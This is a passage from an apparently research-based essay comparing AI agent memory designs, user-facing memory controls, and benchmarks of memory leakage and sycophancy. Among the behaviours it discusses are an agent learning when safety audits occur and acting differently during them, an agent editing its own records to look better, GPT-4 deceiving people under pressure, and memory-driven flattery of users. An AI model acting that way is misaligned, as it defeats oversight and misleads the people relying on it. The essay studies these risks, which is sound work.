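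The claim about speed has had the least testing. Feng and colleagues reported 0.44 to 0.62 seconds per question for ElasticMem with the 7B model, but they timed only opaque systems. Zhang, Yang and colleagues timed both forms, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. With 10,000 tokens of context, the opaque MemGen took 9 seconds and the text-based A-Mem took 42. But A-Mem is a slow way to store text. Cai and colleagues found that it needed 34 minutes and $0.97 to process 100,000 tokens of conversation, whereas Threader took 18 seconds and made no language model calls. A text memory can also answer quickly with a much larger model. *MEMOIR* (2026) reports 1.18 seconds per question with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Memory in weights needs no retrieval when the user asks a question, but Fang and colleagues' version requires a round of training after every session.

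### From small models to frontier systems

These studies ran opaque memory on models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, partly because companies do not give outsiders access to the internals of their best models. Researchers need that access to insert vectors or attach an adapter.

Within this range, larger models did not eliminate opaque memory's advantage. Fang and colleagues' method beat text retrieval with 4B, 9B and 27B models. ElasticMem led the best text system by about 34 points with a 3B model and 40 points with a 7B model. MemGen trailed full-text reading by eight points with a 1.5B model but matched it with an 8B model.

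Better models also make better use of text. Threader's score on LongMemEval rose from 80.6% with GPT-5-nano to 90.6% with the larger GPT-5-mini, a model well below the frontier. Another form of memory could add at most 9.4 points to that score, so the 40-point leads seen with small models cannot carry over to this test. An opaque memory might still give a frontier agent a large advantage in month-long work, where experience is harder to put into words than a user's preferences, but none of these tests measured that.

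### What readability buys

Suppose an engineer fixes the billing fault in the fourth week, so the assistant's note is now wrong. With text memory, the engineer can search for "billing", read the entry and delete it. If the assistant has already postponed a repair because of the note, the engineer can check a log of its prompts to confirm that the note was included. This kind of *attribution* shows what information the model had, though not what made it act. A company can also use a different model to filter the notes for passwords or customer names, even long after the assistant wrote them.

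Selective deletion could also help with a larger risk. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, warns that an agent that remembers its own past could learn when safety audits take place and behave differently during them. DeChant thinks an agent's own history may be the easiest kind of information to keep from it because, unlike facts about the world, that history isn't available all over the internet. But people can delete notes about audits only if they can find them.

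DeChant proposes four principles for agent memory. The table compares how well each form meets them.

| Principle | Text | Internal states | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can interpret memories | Yes | Only through a translation into words | Only by questioning the model |
| Users can add and delete memories | Yes, one at a time | If entries are separate, but not if they are blended | Adding takes training, and deletion is unreliable |
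| Memory can be detached from the system | Yes | Usually | An adapter can, but changes to the main weights cannot |
| The agent cannot edit its memories | Only if the system prevents it | Only if the system prevents it | Later training can overwrite earlier facts |

Opaque designs differ widely in how well they meet these principles. ElasticMem keeps each passage separate, with the original text beside its vectors, so a user could find and delete one passage. In RPMem, the engineer could not remove the billing fact from the blended memory, so the system would have to rebuild the memory without that session. Fang and colleagues' adapter is easy to detach, but detaching it also removes everything else it has learned about that user.

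DeChant accepts that complete, directly readable records may be impractical, particularly for video, and that compressed memories may need translating. *NextMem* (2026) compresses memories into vectors that a model can turn back into the original text. A faithful translation would satisfy the first principle. But a reader would still have to trust that the translation includes everything in the vectors that affects the agent's behavior, which is hard to check.

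Text has no built-in advantage on the fourth principle. DeChant argues that agents should not change their memories after forming them, because an agent rewarded according to its own record could improve the record instead of its work. Many agents can rewrite their own notes, so a text memory meets this principle only if the system restricts who can change the file. ElasticMem's opaque store, by contrast, is read-only while the agent works.

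### Three objections

Mallen worried that text memory may be uncompetitive. For now, requiring it would take little away from most products, since Fang and colleagues say that the memory of agents in commercial use is "built almost exclusively from text". If companies adopt opaque memory, requiring text would lower scores by eight points on HaluMem, the gap between weights and the best text system, and by 16 on LoCoMo. None of these studies measured how much harm people prevented by reading an agent's memory, so the lost performance can't be compared with the harm prevented, either for everyday failures or for drifting values. Any benefit also depends on whether people read the memory.

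The second objection is that people can read a memory and still miss its effect. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner go to a neighbor's apartment to borrow sugar. Later, when it has to bake cookies, it enters the apartment uninvited because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. The record of the first visit would be accurate and would look harmless to a reader. Entries that are harmless individually can also cause problems together. Researchers have found that several hundred examples in a prompt can override a model's safeguards, and DeChant suggests that a collection of retrieved memories could do the same by accident. Writing things down also doesn't make an agent honest. In one simulation that DeChant cites, GPT-4 was under pressure to break the law, and it deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. People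 who read an agent's memory therefore also need to test how the agent behaves when that memory is loaded.

The third objection, from Subramani and colleagues, is that text files are easy to copy. A thief could give an agent's notes to almost any other model. Adapters and stored vectors are files too, but they normally work only with the model they were made for. That protection may not last. Companies replace their models regularly and do not want to lose what the old ones learned, so Zhao and colleagues designed RPMem to let its memory move to a new model once somebody trains a new decoder. The main defense for both text and opaque memory is to control who can access the files.

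### A readable record with an opaque index

A system can keep its records in words and use opaque methods only to find them. Ordinary text retrieval already does this to some extent, since people can't read embeddings. LatentGraphMem, the design in *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval*, goes further. It breaks documents into short statements such as "Life in the Freezer, release year, 1993", stores a vector for each and trains a model to pick out at most 30 that bear on the question. The answering model receives those statements as words. With Qwen3-8B, this scored 63.3%, almost nine points more than either full-text reading or MemGen. With 1.5B models and 10,000 tokens of context, it took about 14 seconds, which was slower than MemGen but three times as fast as A-Mem. A person can read all the evidence the answering model receives, but not why the system selected it.

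Fang and colleagues combine the two forms in the opposite order. The model first answers from memory stored in an adapter's weights, and a checker compares the answer with a text store. If the text does not support the answer, the original model writes a new one from the retrieved notes, without the adapter. This raised the score on HaluMem from 59.9% to 66.1%, although accuracy fell on questions where memories conflict.

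Each hybrid outperformed the text-only systems in its own study, but the two differ in safety. In LatentGraphMem, the answering model's weights stay fixed and it receives memories as text. In Fang and colleagues' system, experience still changes the weights that produce the first answer. The checker can catch a wrong address or an invented date, but because it compares facts with notes, it would not detect whether the same training had also changed the model's values.

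## Do people find and correct errors in the memory they are shown?

Readable memory reduces risk only if someone opens it, notices a mistake and corrects it in a way that changes later answers. Studies of real ChatGPT accounts show how entries get into memory, and companies document the controls they offer, but neither source shows how often people use those controls or how many mistakes they catch.

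### Four levels of visibility

How much a reader can catch depends on what the system displays. If the engineer can see the full stored record, they can find and delete the maintenance assistant's outdated note about the billing fault.

A *generated summary* is a separate text that a model writes from the store. It might read "familiar with the nightly tests and their usual faults", which is true and gives the engineer no reason to look further. If the engineer corrects the summary, the incorrect note is fixed only if the system carries the change back to the store.

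A *notice* appears when the system saves something. On 3 March, it would have shown a note that was correct at the time. Notices therefore help with facts that are wrong from the start but do little about facts that go out of date. The engineer can also *ask* the assistant what it remembers about billing, but the answer depends on what the assistant retrieves for that question. Asking it to forget the note works only if it then changes the store.

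Even after a user deletes a fact from the full record, the old transcript can still contain it, and an assistant that can search past conversations may find it again.

### From a list to a summary in ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, users could search a list of entries that ChatGPT had written during conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new design in June 2026, describes two weaknesses of these "saved memories": ChatGPT retained only what it had written down, and entries became outdated. For example, a user who had mentioned being in Singapore could still get recommendations for restaurants there after flying home.

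In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats to update ChatGPT's memory without the user asking. After that, reading every saved entry no longer showed users everything that could affect an answer. The June 2026 version relies on this process and shows the highlights in a summary that users can correct. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for more detail on a topic. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports that by September the summary was the default, and users had to switch back to the older system to see individual entries.

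ChatGPT's new memory system performs better on OpenAI's own tests but still leaves many errors for users to correct. Between 2025 and 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

But the summary may not show users what needs correcting. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the summary can omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to raise a topic but does not delete the source. To remove a fact fully, the user has to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete the chats that mention it, and deal with any files or connected apps that contain it. OpenAI may keep logs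 of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Below some answers, ChatGPT lists the chats, files or memories it used. This helps users trace a wrong answer to its source, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

Some people relied on the older list of saved memories. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user described using the list as "a lightweight configuration layer" and called its replacement by a summary "really disruptive". Someone who uses memory this way needs to control the exact wording, which they can't do if ChatGPT keeps rewriting the summary.

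### Gemini and Claude

Google also added a Memory summary to Gemini in November 2026. An older list, described in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, lets users edit or delete items one by one. The summary sorts personal details into categories such as work and relationships, lets users edit them directly and keeps a history of changes, as Keverenge (2026) explains in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*. Google officially offers the summary to adult subscribers in the US, but Keverenge could open it on a free account elsewhere.

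Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, typed a request for Gemini to delete the stored fact that Ellis had two cats. Afterwards Gemini could not answer how many cats Ellis had, but it retained the fact that Ellis had changed something about cats. If the deleted fact had been a pregnancy or a court case, that remnant would have revealed much of what the user wanted to hide. Ellis also found that Gemini gives inconsistent and sometimes incomplete answers when asked what it remembers.

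Anthropic went the other way, from a single summary to separate topics. Claude used to condense past chats into a summary that it updated every 24 hours, which Anthropic replaced in August 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the topics as short files that Claude writes during the chat and that users can read, edit or delete. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the list of topics contains everything Claude remembers. Claude saves information on sensitive subjects such as health only if the user has allowed it, and displays a notice when it does. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories that came from it.

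| Product | What the user can read | How the user changes it | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, current memory | A high-level summary, and sources below some answers | Type a correction or delete an item | Details missing from the summary; old chats, files and app data |
| ChatGPT, saved memories | A list of entries | Edit or delete each entry | The original chat; logs for up to 30 days |
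| Gemini, Memory summary | A summary by category, and a history of changes | Edit the text or type a request | Old chats; in one test, knowledge that the user had made a change |
| Claude, topics | Every topic, as a short file | Edit or delete each topic | The original chat, which Claude can search on paid plans |

### Who starts a memory?

Two groups of researchers studied saved memories by asking people to download and donate their ChatGPT histories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had 80 donors, mostly from the United States and Europe. Of these, 65 had saved memories, with 2,050 entries in total. The researchers searched the message before each entry for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found a request in 84 cases. ChatGPT started the other 96% of entries without a detected request.

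Zaman and Hoque analysed 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for similar terms in several languages and accepted near matches to allow for typing errors and variant spellings. They detected no request for 95.36% of entries.

The two results are close for such different samples, but both methods can miss implicit requests to remember something. A user who writes "from now on, give me metric units" plainly wants ChatGPT to keep that preference, yet a keyword search could easily miss it. The true share of memories that ChatGPT creates without being asked may therefore be somewhat lower.

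Both figures measure who starts a memory, not whether users later correct it. The method could also miss corrections. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a restaurant in York and the user replies, "I live in Leeds now." If ChatGPT then updates its memory, the search finds no command, so the update is counted as ChatGPT's own. The search would also miss an entry that a user deleted from the settings menu, because no chat message precedes the deletion. Repeating the studies on the newer system would be hard if, as Zaman and Hoque believe, the current data export leaves out memory entries.

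The studies are more informative about what there is to correct. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of memory entries to be directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT. The other 16% aren't necessarily wrong, and a grounded entry can become wrong later. Zaman and Hoque describe a subtler problem, in which ChatGPT records a passing complaint as a lasting trait. In one example, which they altered to protect the user, a question about symptoms became the entry that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". A user skimming the list a month later might well leave this uncorrected, because it was true when they asked the question.

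### What people notice

*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with eight users of AI companions about memory. One user's companion brought up a cold from weeks earlier. Another user had to correct a romantic backstory that the companion had invented for a fictional character. A third reported trouble with memory every three or four days. These errors all surfaced in conversation, so nobody had to read through a list to find them. Three of the eight users talked about inspecting or changing what the companion stored, and one wanted it to ask before using a memory. Eight interviews can't show how common any of this is, and people who want an editing tool may still not use it.

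If people mostly correct the errors they run into, they will miss errors whose effects they can't see. ChatGPT can use a remembered location or diet to word a web search. If the location is out of date, a search for restaurants returns results that are obviously in the wrong city. But if ChatGPT's memory wrongly includes a dislike of spicy food, some restaurants never appear, and the user can't tell what is missing.

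Researchers could test this by planting false entries among true ones, with participants' consent, and giving some people the full list and others a summary. They would need to measure three probabilities: that a person opens the memory, that someone who opens it notices a given error, and that the correction takes effect. The share of errors corrected is the product:

$$c = p_{\text{open}} \times p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{fix}}$$

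As an invented example, if one user in five opens the memory, those readers notice half the errors, and 80% of corrections work, then only 8% of errors disappear. None of the three companies' help pages gives a figure for any of these probabilities, and neither study of donated data set out to measure them. We therefore have no estimate of risk reduction to use in readable memory's cost ratio, even for everyday failures.

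### What checking costs

The usefulness lost to reading time is easier to estimate. In Dash and colleagues' study, the 65 donors with memories had about 32 entries each. At ten seconds per entry, reading them all would take a little over five minutes. An agent that works for a month would presumably write many more notes that are also harder to review.

Asking for approval before each save would interrupt people rarely on average. Zaman and Hoque's donors had one saved entry for every 154 of the 1,086,489 messages they sent. But the interruptions would cluster. In the conversations that produced memories, Dash and colleagues counted one entry for every 11 messages. Approval also fits poorly with a background process that keeps revising a profile of the user from many chats, because there is no obvious moment to ask.

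Saving only what users explicitly request would lose much more. Based on the two studies' figures, it would remove about 95% of entries, most of which accurately reflect what the user said. Some users would learn to ask more often, but they would then be doing work the assistant now does for them.

ChatGPT's higher scores came with a better automatic method of forming memories, and a company could use such a method and still show users everything it produced. Claude already saves topics automatically and shows them in a list that Anthropic describes as complete. People who never open the list lose nothing, so providing it could be worthwhile even if readers catch few errors.

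Users who are shown the memory could come to trust it appropriately or too much. A user who has corrected an entry and seen the answers improve has good reason to trust the memory more. A user who mistakes a partial summary for the whole record will trust it too much and may stop checking it.

### Flattering entries and outside auditors

Users know better than anyone whether they have two cats, but they are less able to judge an entry such as "The user is an exceptionally gifted writer who doesn't need basic feedback." The entry is pleasant to read and may repeat something the user said. It does harm later, in a different conversation, when the assistant is too lenient about a weak draft. A check that the entry is grounded in the original conversation would pass it if the user had said it.

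The complaints Guo and colleagues collected are consistent with this. Users objected when companions treated them as introverted or guarded, or assumed they wanted a listener. None of the reported complaints was about an overly kind description. This is only weak evidence, because the study had eight people. But stored facts about a user can make an assistant more agreeable, so the entries users are least likely to challenge may be among the more harmful.

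A professional auditor has no reason to enjoy the compliment, and could give the assistant the same draft with and without the entry to see whether the criticism softens. Expertise also helps when checking a work agent's notes. If the maintenance assistant has written that the backup account "doesn't need approval", a busy engineer may welcome the shortcut, while a security specialist would ask who decided that. An auditor with access to many accounts could also notice the same odd instruction in several of them.

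Auditors of personal memories can't tell whether a private fact is still true, and their reading intrudes on the user's privacy. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of entries, and one of their examples records a user's fear of failure. Trained readers also disagree. When two of the researchers independently labelled 100 entries for personal data, they agreed on 88%, and deciding whether an entry will do harm is surely harder.

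Auditors also need access to the memory. On Claude's business plans, Anthropic does not let account owners view or edit a member's memories, and it does not log members' edits, although data exports include the entries. This protects employees, but an auditor could struggle to tell whether someone had removed a note before the review.

Looking for drift in an AI's values is a different task from checking facts. The summaries in ChatGPT and Gemini describe the user's work, tastes and relationships. They have no obvious place for the kind of note Mallen feared, which would concern how a company treats its AIs or what later copies should do about it. An auditor with the full record could search for such a note, provided the system had stored it as text and the wording made it recognizable. It is unknown how much this would reduce the risk of drift.

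## How much personalization is lost when memory is limited to one area?

Scoped memory limits which requests a stored item can affect, so unlike readable memory, it doesn't need anyone to read it. But an item may be unavailable when it would have helped. This lost personalization is the lost usefulness in the cost ratio.

### A knee injury and a holiday

*EvoMemState* (2026) gives the example of a user who used to enjoy hiking, later came to prefer beaches, and is now recovering from a knee injury. If the user asks an assistant for holiday ideas, a good answer uses all three memories, even though one is about health. If the same user asks for help with a job application, the assistant should ignore the injury. Memory can be scoped in three ways, and each handles these requests differently.

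ChatGPT has a setting called project-only memory. OpenAI explains that chats in such a project can refer to one another but not to conversations outside it. Willison, in *ChatGPT release notes*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT carries nothing from the project into later chats elsewhere. If a user discusses physiotherapy in one project and holidays in another, the assistant has no access to the injury when it plans the trip and may well suggest a week of hiking. The same separation keeps the injury out of a job application written outside the physiotherapy project.

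With a relevance threshold, the system turns the request and every memory into embeddings and passes on only the memories that are similar enough to the request. "Holiday ideas" is closer in meaning to "enjoys hiking" than to "is recovering from a knee injury", so the system may retrieve the hiking preference and miss the injury. A lower threshold would include the injury memory, along with many memories unrelated to holidays.

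A second model, or a small network trained for the purpose, can filter memories by judging whether each one is relevant to the request. A good filter would include the memory of a bad knee when the user is planning a holiday and leave it out when they are writing a job application. But the filter can be wrong, and it adds a step to every answer. Selecting the right memories may also not be enough. *EvoMemState* points out that a model with all three memories can still give too much weight to the old liking for hiking.

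### What PersistBench tests

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete measurements, from tests of 18 models on 500 samples. Each sample has a question and a list of 4 to 16 memories about the user, and the model sees all of them.

In 200 samples, the risk is **cross-domain leakage**, in which a memory from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. One user, who fears deep water after nearly drowning on a scuba trip, asks for visually stunning documentaries about the deep sea. Models tend to add needless warnings about the phobia. Using a memory from another area is not leakage if it improves the answer, so mentioning a knee injury in a holiday plan would be fine.

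Another 200 samples test **memory-induced sycophancy**, in which stored beliefs or attributes lead the model to agree with the user when the question calls for an objective answer. In one example, the model has a stored memory that the user, an engineer, despises daily stand-up meetings. When the engineer asks what a team workflow proposal should include, models endorse the engineer's opinion instead of giving a balanced view.

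The last 100 are beneficial-memory samples, where a good answer depends on a stored fact. They are needed to measure usefulness, because a model that ignored its memory completely would score very well on the other samples.

The median failure rate was 53% for leakage, about 97% for sycophancy and 16.5% for beneficial memory. Leakage varied most, from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. However, GPT-5.2 failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 2% failure rate for beneficial memory and an 18% rate for leakage, so a model can use its memory well and still avoid leaking in most cases.

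Pulipaka and colleagues searched for samples that provoke failure, so these rates don't show how often failures occur in everyday use. A program had a language model write samples, tested them on three other models, and kept varying those that produced the clearest failures. The researchers then tested the best candidates on three more models and checked every surviving sample for realism. In a control experiment with 50 samples of each kind, they replaced the memories with randomly chosen memories from other samples. Leakage fell to between 2% and 20%, depending on the model, and sycophancy to between 6% and 42%. Most of the failures therefore depend on particular combinations of memories and question, and nobody knows how often those combinations occur in ordinary use.

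### What the filters give up

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried to reduce the failures by raising a similarity threshold from 0 to 60%. This cut leakage failures from 50% to 0 and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but beneficial-memory failures rose from 20% to 97%, so the assistant had in effect lost its memory. Beneficial-memory failures rose 1.54 points for each point drop in leakage, and 1.04 points for each point drop in sycophancy.

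A model-based filter did better, using a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose which memories to pass on. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, while beneficial-memory failures rose from 19% to 27%. That is about 0.42 percentage points of added failures for each point of leakage removed. Sycophancy barely changed.

In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), one of whom had also worked on PersistBench, ran the same benchmark on seven models. They tested a threshold of 50%, an instruction to ignore memories unless strictly necessary, and a gentler design that withholds nothing but has a model sort the memories under headings such as "Health" and "Schedule" before the assistant sees them. With fixed headings the sorting model has eleven categories, and with flexible headings it can add up to two more.

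| Restriction | Leakage failures | Beneficial-memory failures | Points lost per point of leakage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 60% (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 0% | 20% → 97% | 1.54 |
| Threshold of 50% (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% → 24.4% | 23.3% → 71.3% | 1.51 |
| Model-based filter (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 31% | 19% → 27% | 0.42 |
| Instruction to ignore memories (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% → 28.1% | 23.3% → 31.6% | 0.30 |
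| Fixed headings (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% → 50.5% | 23.3% → 24.4% | 0.19 |
| Flexible headings (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% → 47.4% | 23.3% → 20.7% | Negative: better on both |

The two threshold tests gave similar results, and in both, usefulness fell by more than risk did. The tradeoff would be even worse for a company that already had the model-based filter. Switching to the 60% threshold would remove the remaining 31 points of leakage but lose another 70 points of usefulness, or about 2.3 points of usefulness for each point of leakage removed.

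The scoring rules make the restrictions look better than they are. A leakage sample counts as failed if any of three answers is bad, while a beneficial-memory sample is scored on only one answer. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, leaked in 32% of samples on one attempt and in 59% over three. If the three attempts failed independently, three-attempt leakage rates of 50% and 31% would correspond to about 21% and 12% on a single attempt. The filter would then remove nine points of leakage instead of 19, and its ratio would be about 0.9. Attempts at the same question tend to fail together, so the true ratio is probably between 0.4 and 0.9.

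The mix of requests matters even more. The ratio of 0.42 is based on requests that need a memory being as common as requests that risk a leak. If the first kind is ten times as common, the filter loses 4.2 helpful answers for each leak it prevents. An assistant that mostly handles sensitive matters might have the opposite mix. A company could estimate its own mix from its logs, but PersistBench was not designed to measure this.

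Removing all memory does badly on other tests too. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a filter that can keep, drop or rewrite each memory. A rewritten memory might begin with a warning that it records the user's belief and not an established fact. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 44.0% with the filter and 13.5% with no memory. However, the filter was not clearly better than attaching such a warning to every memory, which requires no decision about what to withhold.

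### When the memory is on topic

Scoping suits leakage because a leaked memory comes from the wrong area. It is less suited to sycophancy, where the memory often comes from the same area as the question. The engineer's opinion of stand-up meetings and the question are both about work, so separating memory by project would not keep the opinion out, and a relevance filter would probably let it through. The 60% threshold reduced sycophancy only because it removed nearly everything.

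In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested only memories that were accurate and relevant to the question. Adding them lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. In one example, the assistant's memory includes the fact that the user is a cardiologist. That should affect how technical an explanation of new treatment guidelines is, but it should not lead the assistant to choose the treatment the user prefers when the patient's test results favor another. To prevent this kind of error, a system has to control how the model uses a memory as well as whether the model receives it.

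Agents that take actions have a related problem, **tool-call drift**, in which a stored trait changes the settings an agent chooses in work where the trait should not apply. If the maintenance assistant remembers that an engineer is impatient with restaurant bookings, it might skip validation before a software release. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 105 scenarios involving traits such as impatience, thrift and tolerance for risk. Across the models, memories of such traits degraded the agents' settings at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers iteratively refined the scenarios as a stress test, so these rates also do not show how often the problem occurs in everyday use. Relevance filters reduced the drift but did not eliminate it.

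Keeping memories from personal and work projects separate should prevent the engineer's impatience about the restaurant from influencing how the AI handles the software release. It would not help if the engineer had shown the same impatience while discussing the software.

### A filter that improves the product

Flexible headings reduced leakage and improved the use of helpful memories. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, report a similar double gain for MemGate, a small network that sits between the memory store and the model. Instead of ranking memories by raw similarity, it first looks at the request $q$ and a memory $v_m$ together and produces a mask $G$, a list of values between 0 and 1. It multiplies the memory's embedding by the mask, number by number, and then measures similarity:

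$$S(q, m) = \cos\big(q,\; v_m \odot G(q, v_m)\big)$$

The mask can weaken whatever makes an unsuitable memory look relevant, so the memory ranks lower. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 1,640 invented examples, each pairing a request with one memory that should influence the answer and one that should not. A training penalty discourages the network from weakening the suitable memories.

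In a test with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, running in the personal agent OpenClaw, MemGate reduced leakage from 27.0% to 3.5%. The score on the LoCoMo conversation test rose from 38.9 to 40.8, and beneficial-memory failures fell from 14.3% to 6.7%. Searching took about 0.12 seconds longer. MemGate also reduced the success rate of a deliberate attack on memory from 16.8% to 4.4%. In this attack, a user first mentions an innocent-looking background detail, such as a hobby, and later makes a harmful request that the detail seems to justify. Sycophancy fell only slightly, from 33.5% to 31.5%.

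How much MemGate helps stronger models depends on how badly they already misuse memory. GPT-5.1 leaked in at most 2% of samples without MemGate, so there was almost no leakage to prevent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed because of tool-call drift in 77% to 91% of scenarios, depending on the memory system. MemGate reduced this to between 26% and 29%, close to the model's 23% failure rate with no memory. But Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness only with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, so their results don't show how much usefulness the stronger models lose in exchange for these reductions.

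### Do the gains survive a rival's test?

The people who designed the methods reported all these gains. Ning and colleagues ran several of the methods on PersistBench to compare them with their own system, MemAdapter. They used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with five memory systems, and the table gives the average failure rates over the five.

| Method | Leakage | Sycophancy | Beneficial memory |
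|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 34.3% | 79.5% | 2.6% |
| Flexible headings | 36.0% | 76.7% | 2.4% |
| MemGate | 35.2% | 78.4% | 3.2% |
| Self-ReCheck | 24.8% | 77.1% | 5.2% |
| MemAdapter | 29.7% | 54.1% | 3.6% |

Neither MemGate nor flexible headings reduced leakage on average. MemGate's effect ranged from a 4.5-point drop with one memory system to a six-point rise with another, and headings raised leakage slightly with all five. With 200 samples, a rate of 35% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the small rises may be due to chance. But MemGate's original drop of 23.5 points was far too large to be due to chance, and no drop here was close to that size.

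The set-up may partly explain the difference. In this test, each memory system chose a set of memories before the added method saw them. MemGate passes on the highest-ranked candidates, so it can exclude a memory only if there are more candidates than places. Headings also have less to sort out when a search has already removed much of the unrelated material. In addition, researchers testing a competitor's method have little reason to tune it carefully. Even so, a company that installed MemGate with a different model and memory system could not count on the original result. MemGate did improve most of the scores on MemSyco-Bench, another benchmark in the same study.

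An instruction that Pulipaka and colleagues optimized automatically also failed to carry over to another study. In their tests on five models, it gave one of the best balances between safety and usefulness, largely because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded well to it. When Hannoon and colleagues tested it on seven models, leakage averaged 56.2% with or without it.

Self-ReCheck, which came from neither team, filters out memories the answer does not need. It did reduce leakage, by 9.5 points, but it also reduced usefulness by 2.6 points, or 0.27 points for each point of leakage removed. That ratio is fairly close to the 0.42 for the model-based filter in PersistBench. The most dependable result is therefore that a filter removes only a quarter to two-fifths of leakage failures and makes the assistant somewhat worse at using helpful memories.

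MemAdapter addresses sycophancy by changing how the model uses each memory. The model first lists several kinds of request in which a memory might come up and identifies what the memory could justify in each. For the cardiologist, the memory could justify technical language but not a choice of treatment. The model then determines how much each memory should influence the current answer, writes the answer, and checks that every major part has proper support.

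This lowered sycophancy by 25.4 points and raised beneficial-memory failures by one point, a ratio of 0.04. On the benchmark alone, that is far better than any of the filters. But the ratio leaves out the time and money spent on three rounds of reasoning for every answer. Much of the benefit seems to come from the extra reasoning. On MemSyco-Bench, MemAdapter raised average accuracy by about 19 points with two of the memory systems, and three rounds of reflection alone achieved at least 70% of that gain.

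With a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, MemAdapter still raised overall accuracy on MemSyco-Bench with all five memory systems, but the score for personalized use of memory fell with three of them, by up to nine points. Like MemGate's designers, MemAdapter's designers are reporting good results for their own method, and five of them helped build MemSyco-Bench. MemAdapter needs the same kind of outside test that Ning and colleagues gave MemGate.

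### Deciding what to store

A system can also filter earlier, when it decides what to save. The right choice differs from person to person. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who needs the assistant to remember earlier sessions about recipes but asks only one-off questions about travel. Bob is planning a honeymoon, and his one-off questions are about recipes. The study simulated 20 such users over 15 to 20 months, with a limit on how much the memory could hold. Skipping exactly the right sessions left much more room for useful memories, but the methods tested for identifying those sessions achieved only small gains.

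*Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) improves on this with a filter that keeps learning from each user. With a small memory, the filter beat storing everything by about seven percentage points, and filters based on a language model did about as well. With a large memory, the learned filter still beat storing everything by one to four points, but the language-model filters did worse than storing everything. This is probably because discarding a memory makes room for a better one only when space is short. A storage restriction that seems harmless in a test with a small memory can therefore make a product with a large memory less useful.

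### What a project wall would lose

None of these experiments tested limiting memory to a single project, even though ChatGPT already offers this option. The beneficial-memory samples in PersistBench suggest that personalization would suffer when an answer depends on facts stored in different projects, since at least 78 of the 100 samples require the model to combine several stored facts. How often this happens would depend on how people organize their work. Someone with one project for each client would lose little, but if someone kept health and travel in separate projects, the model could not take their knee injury into account when planning a trip.

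Users can make up for some of this loss themselves. The user knows about the injury and can mention it in one sentence when planning the trip. This is harder when an agent made the note. If the maintenance assistant learned about the billing service in one project and investigates failed tests in another, the engineer may not know that a relevant note exists. Walls therefore seem best suited to personal facts that the user remembers and would not want repeated elsewhere. For an agent's working notes, a company could put the wall around a whole client or system instead of each project.

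The tests described here measured only everyday failures. Mallen suggested separate memory banks as a countermeasure to drifting values, and separate banks would limit how many copies of a model could read a persuasive note, regardless of its subject. A relevance filter gives weaker protection, because a note about how a company treats its AIs would pass whenever that subject came up, which is when it could do the most harm. No test included such a note, so it is unknown how much personalization any form of scoping loses relative to the protection it gives against this risk.

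## What is lost and gained when memory expires or is reset?

A note can stay within its project and still become outdated. If an engineer fixes the billing fault on 28 March, the maintenance assistant's 3 March note that billing restarts caused the failed tests will mislead it whenever the tests fail again. Users may never open the memory to correct the note, so a system needs a way to drop or revise notes by itself.

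| Rule | What it removes | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry by age | Every note older than a set limit | Recent notes, including wrong ones |
| Expiry by event | Notes tied to something that has ended or changed, such as a software version | Notes that nobody tied to the event |
| Expiry by disuse | Notes the agent has not retrieved for some time | Often-used notes, including wrong ones |
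| Updating in place | The old content of a note | The corrected note, and other notes based on the old content |
| Reset | Everything stored since a chosen point | The earlier memory, if any, and all that the agent changed elsewhere |

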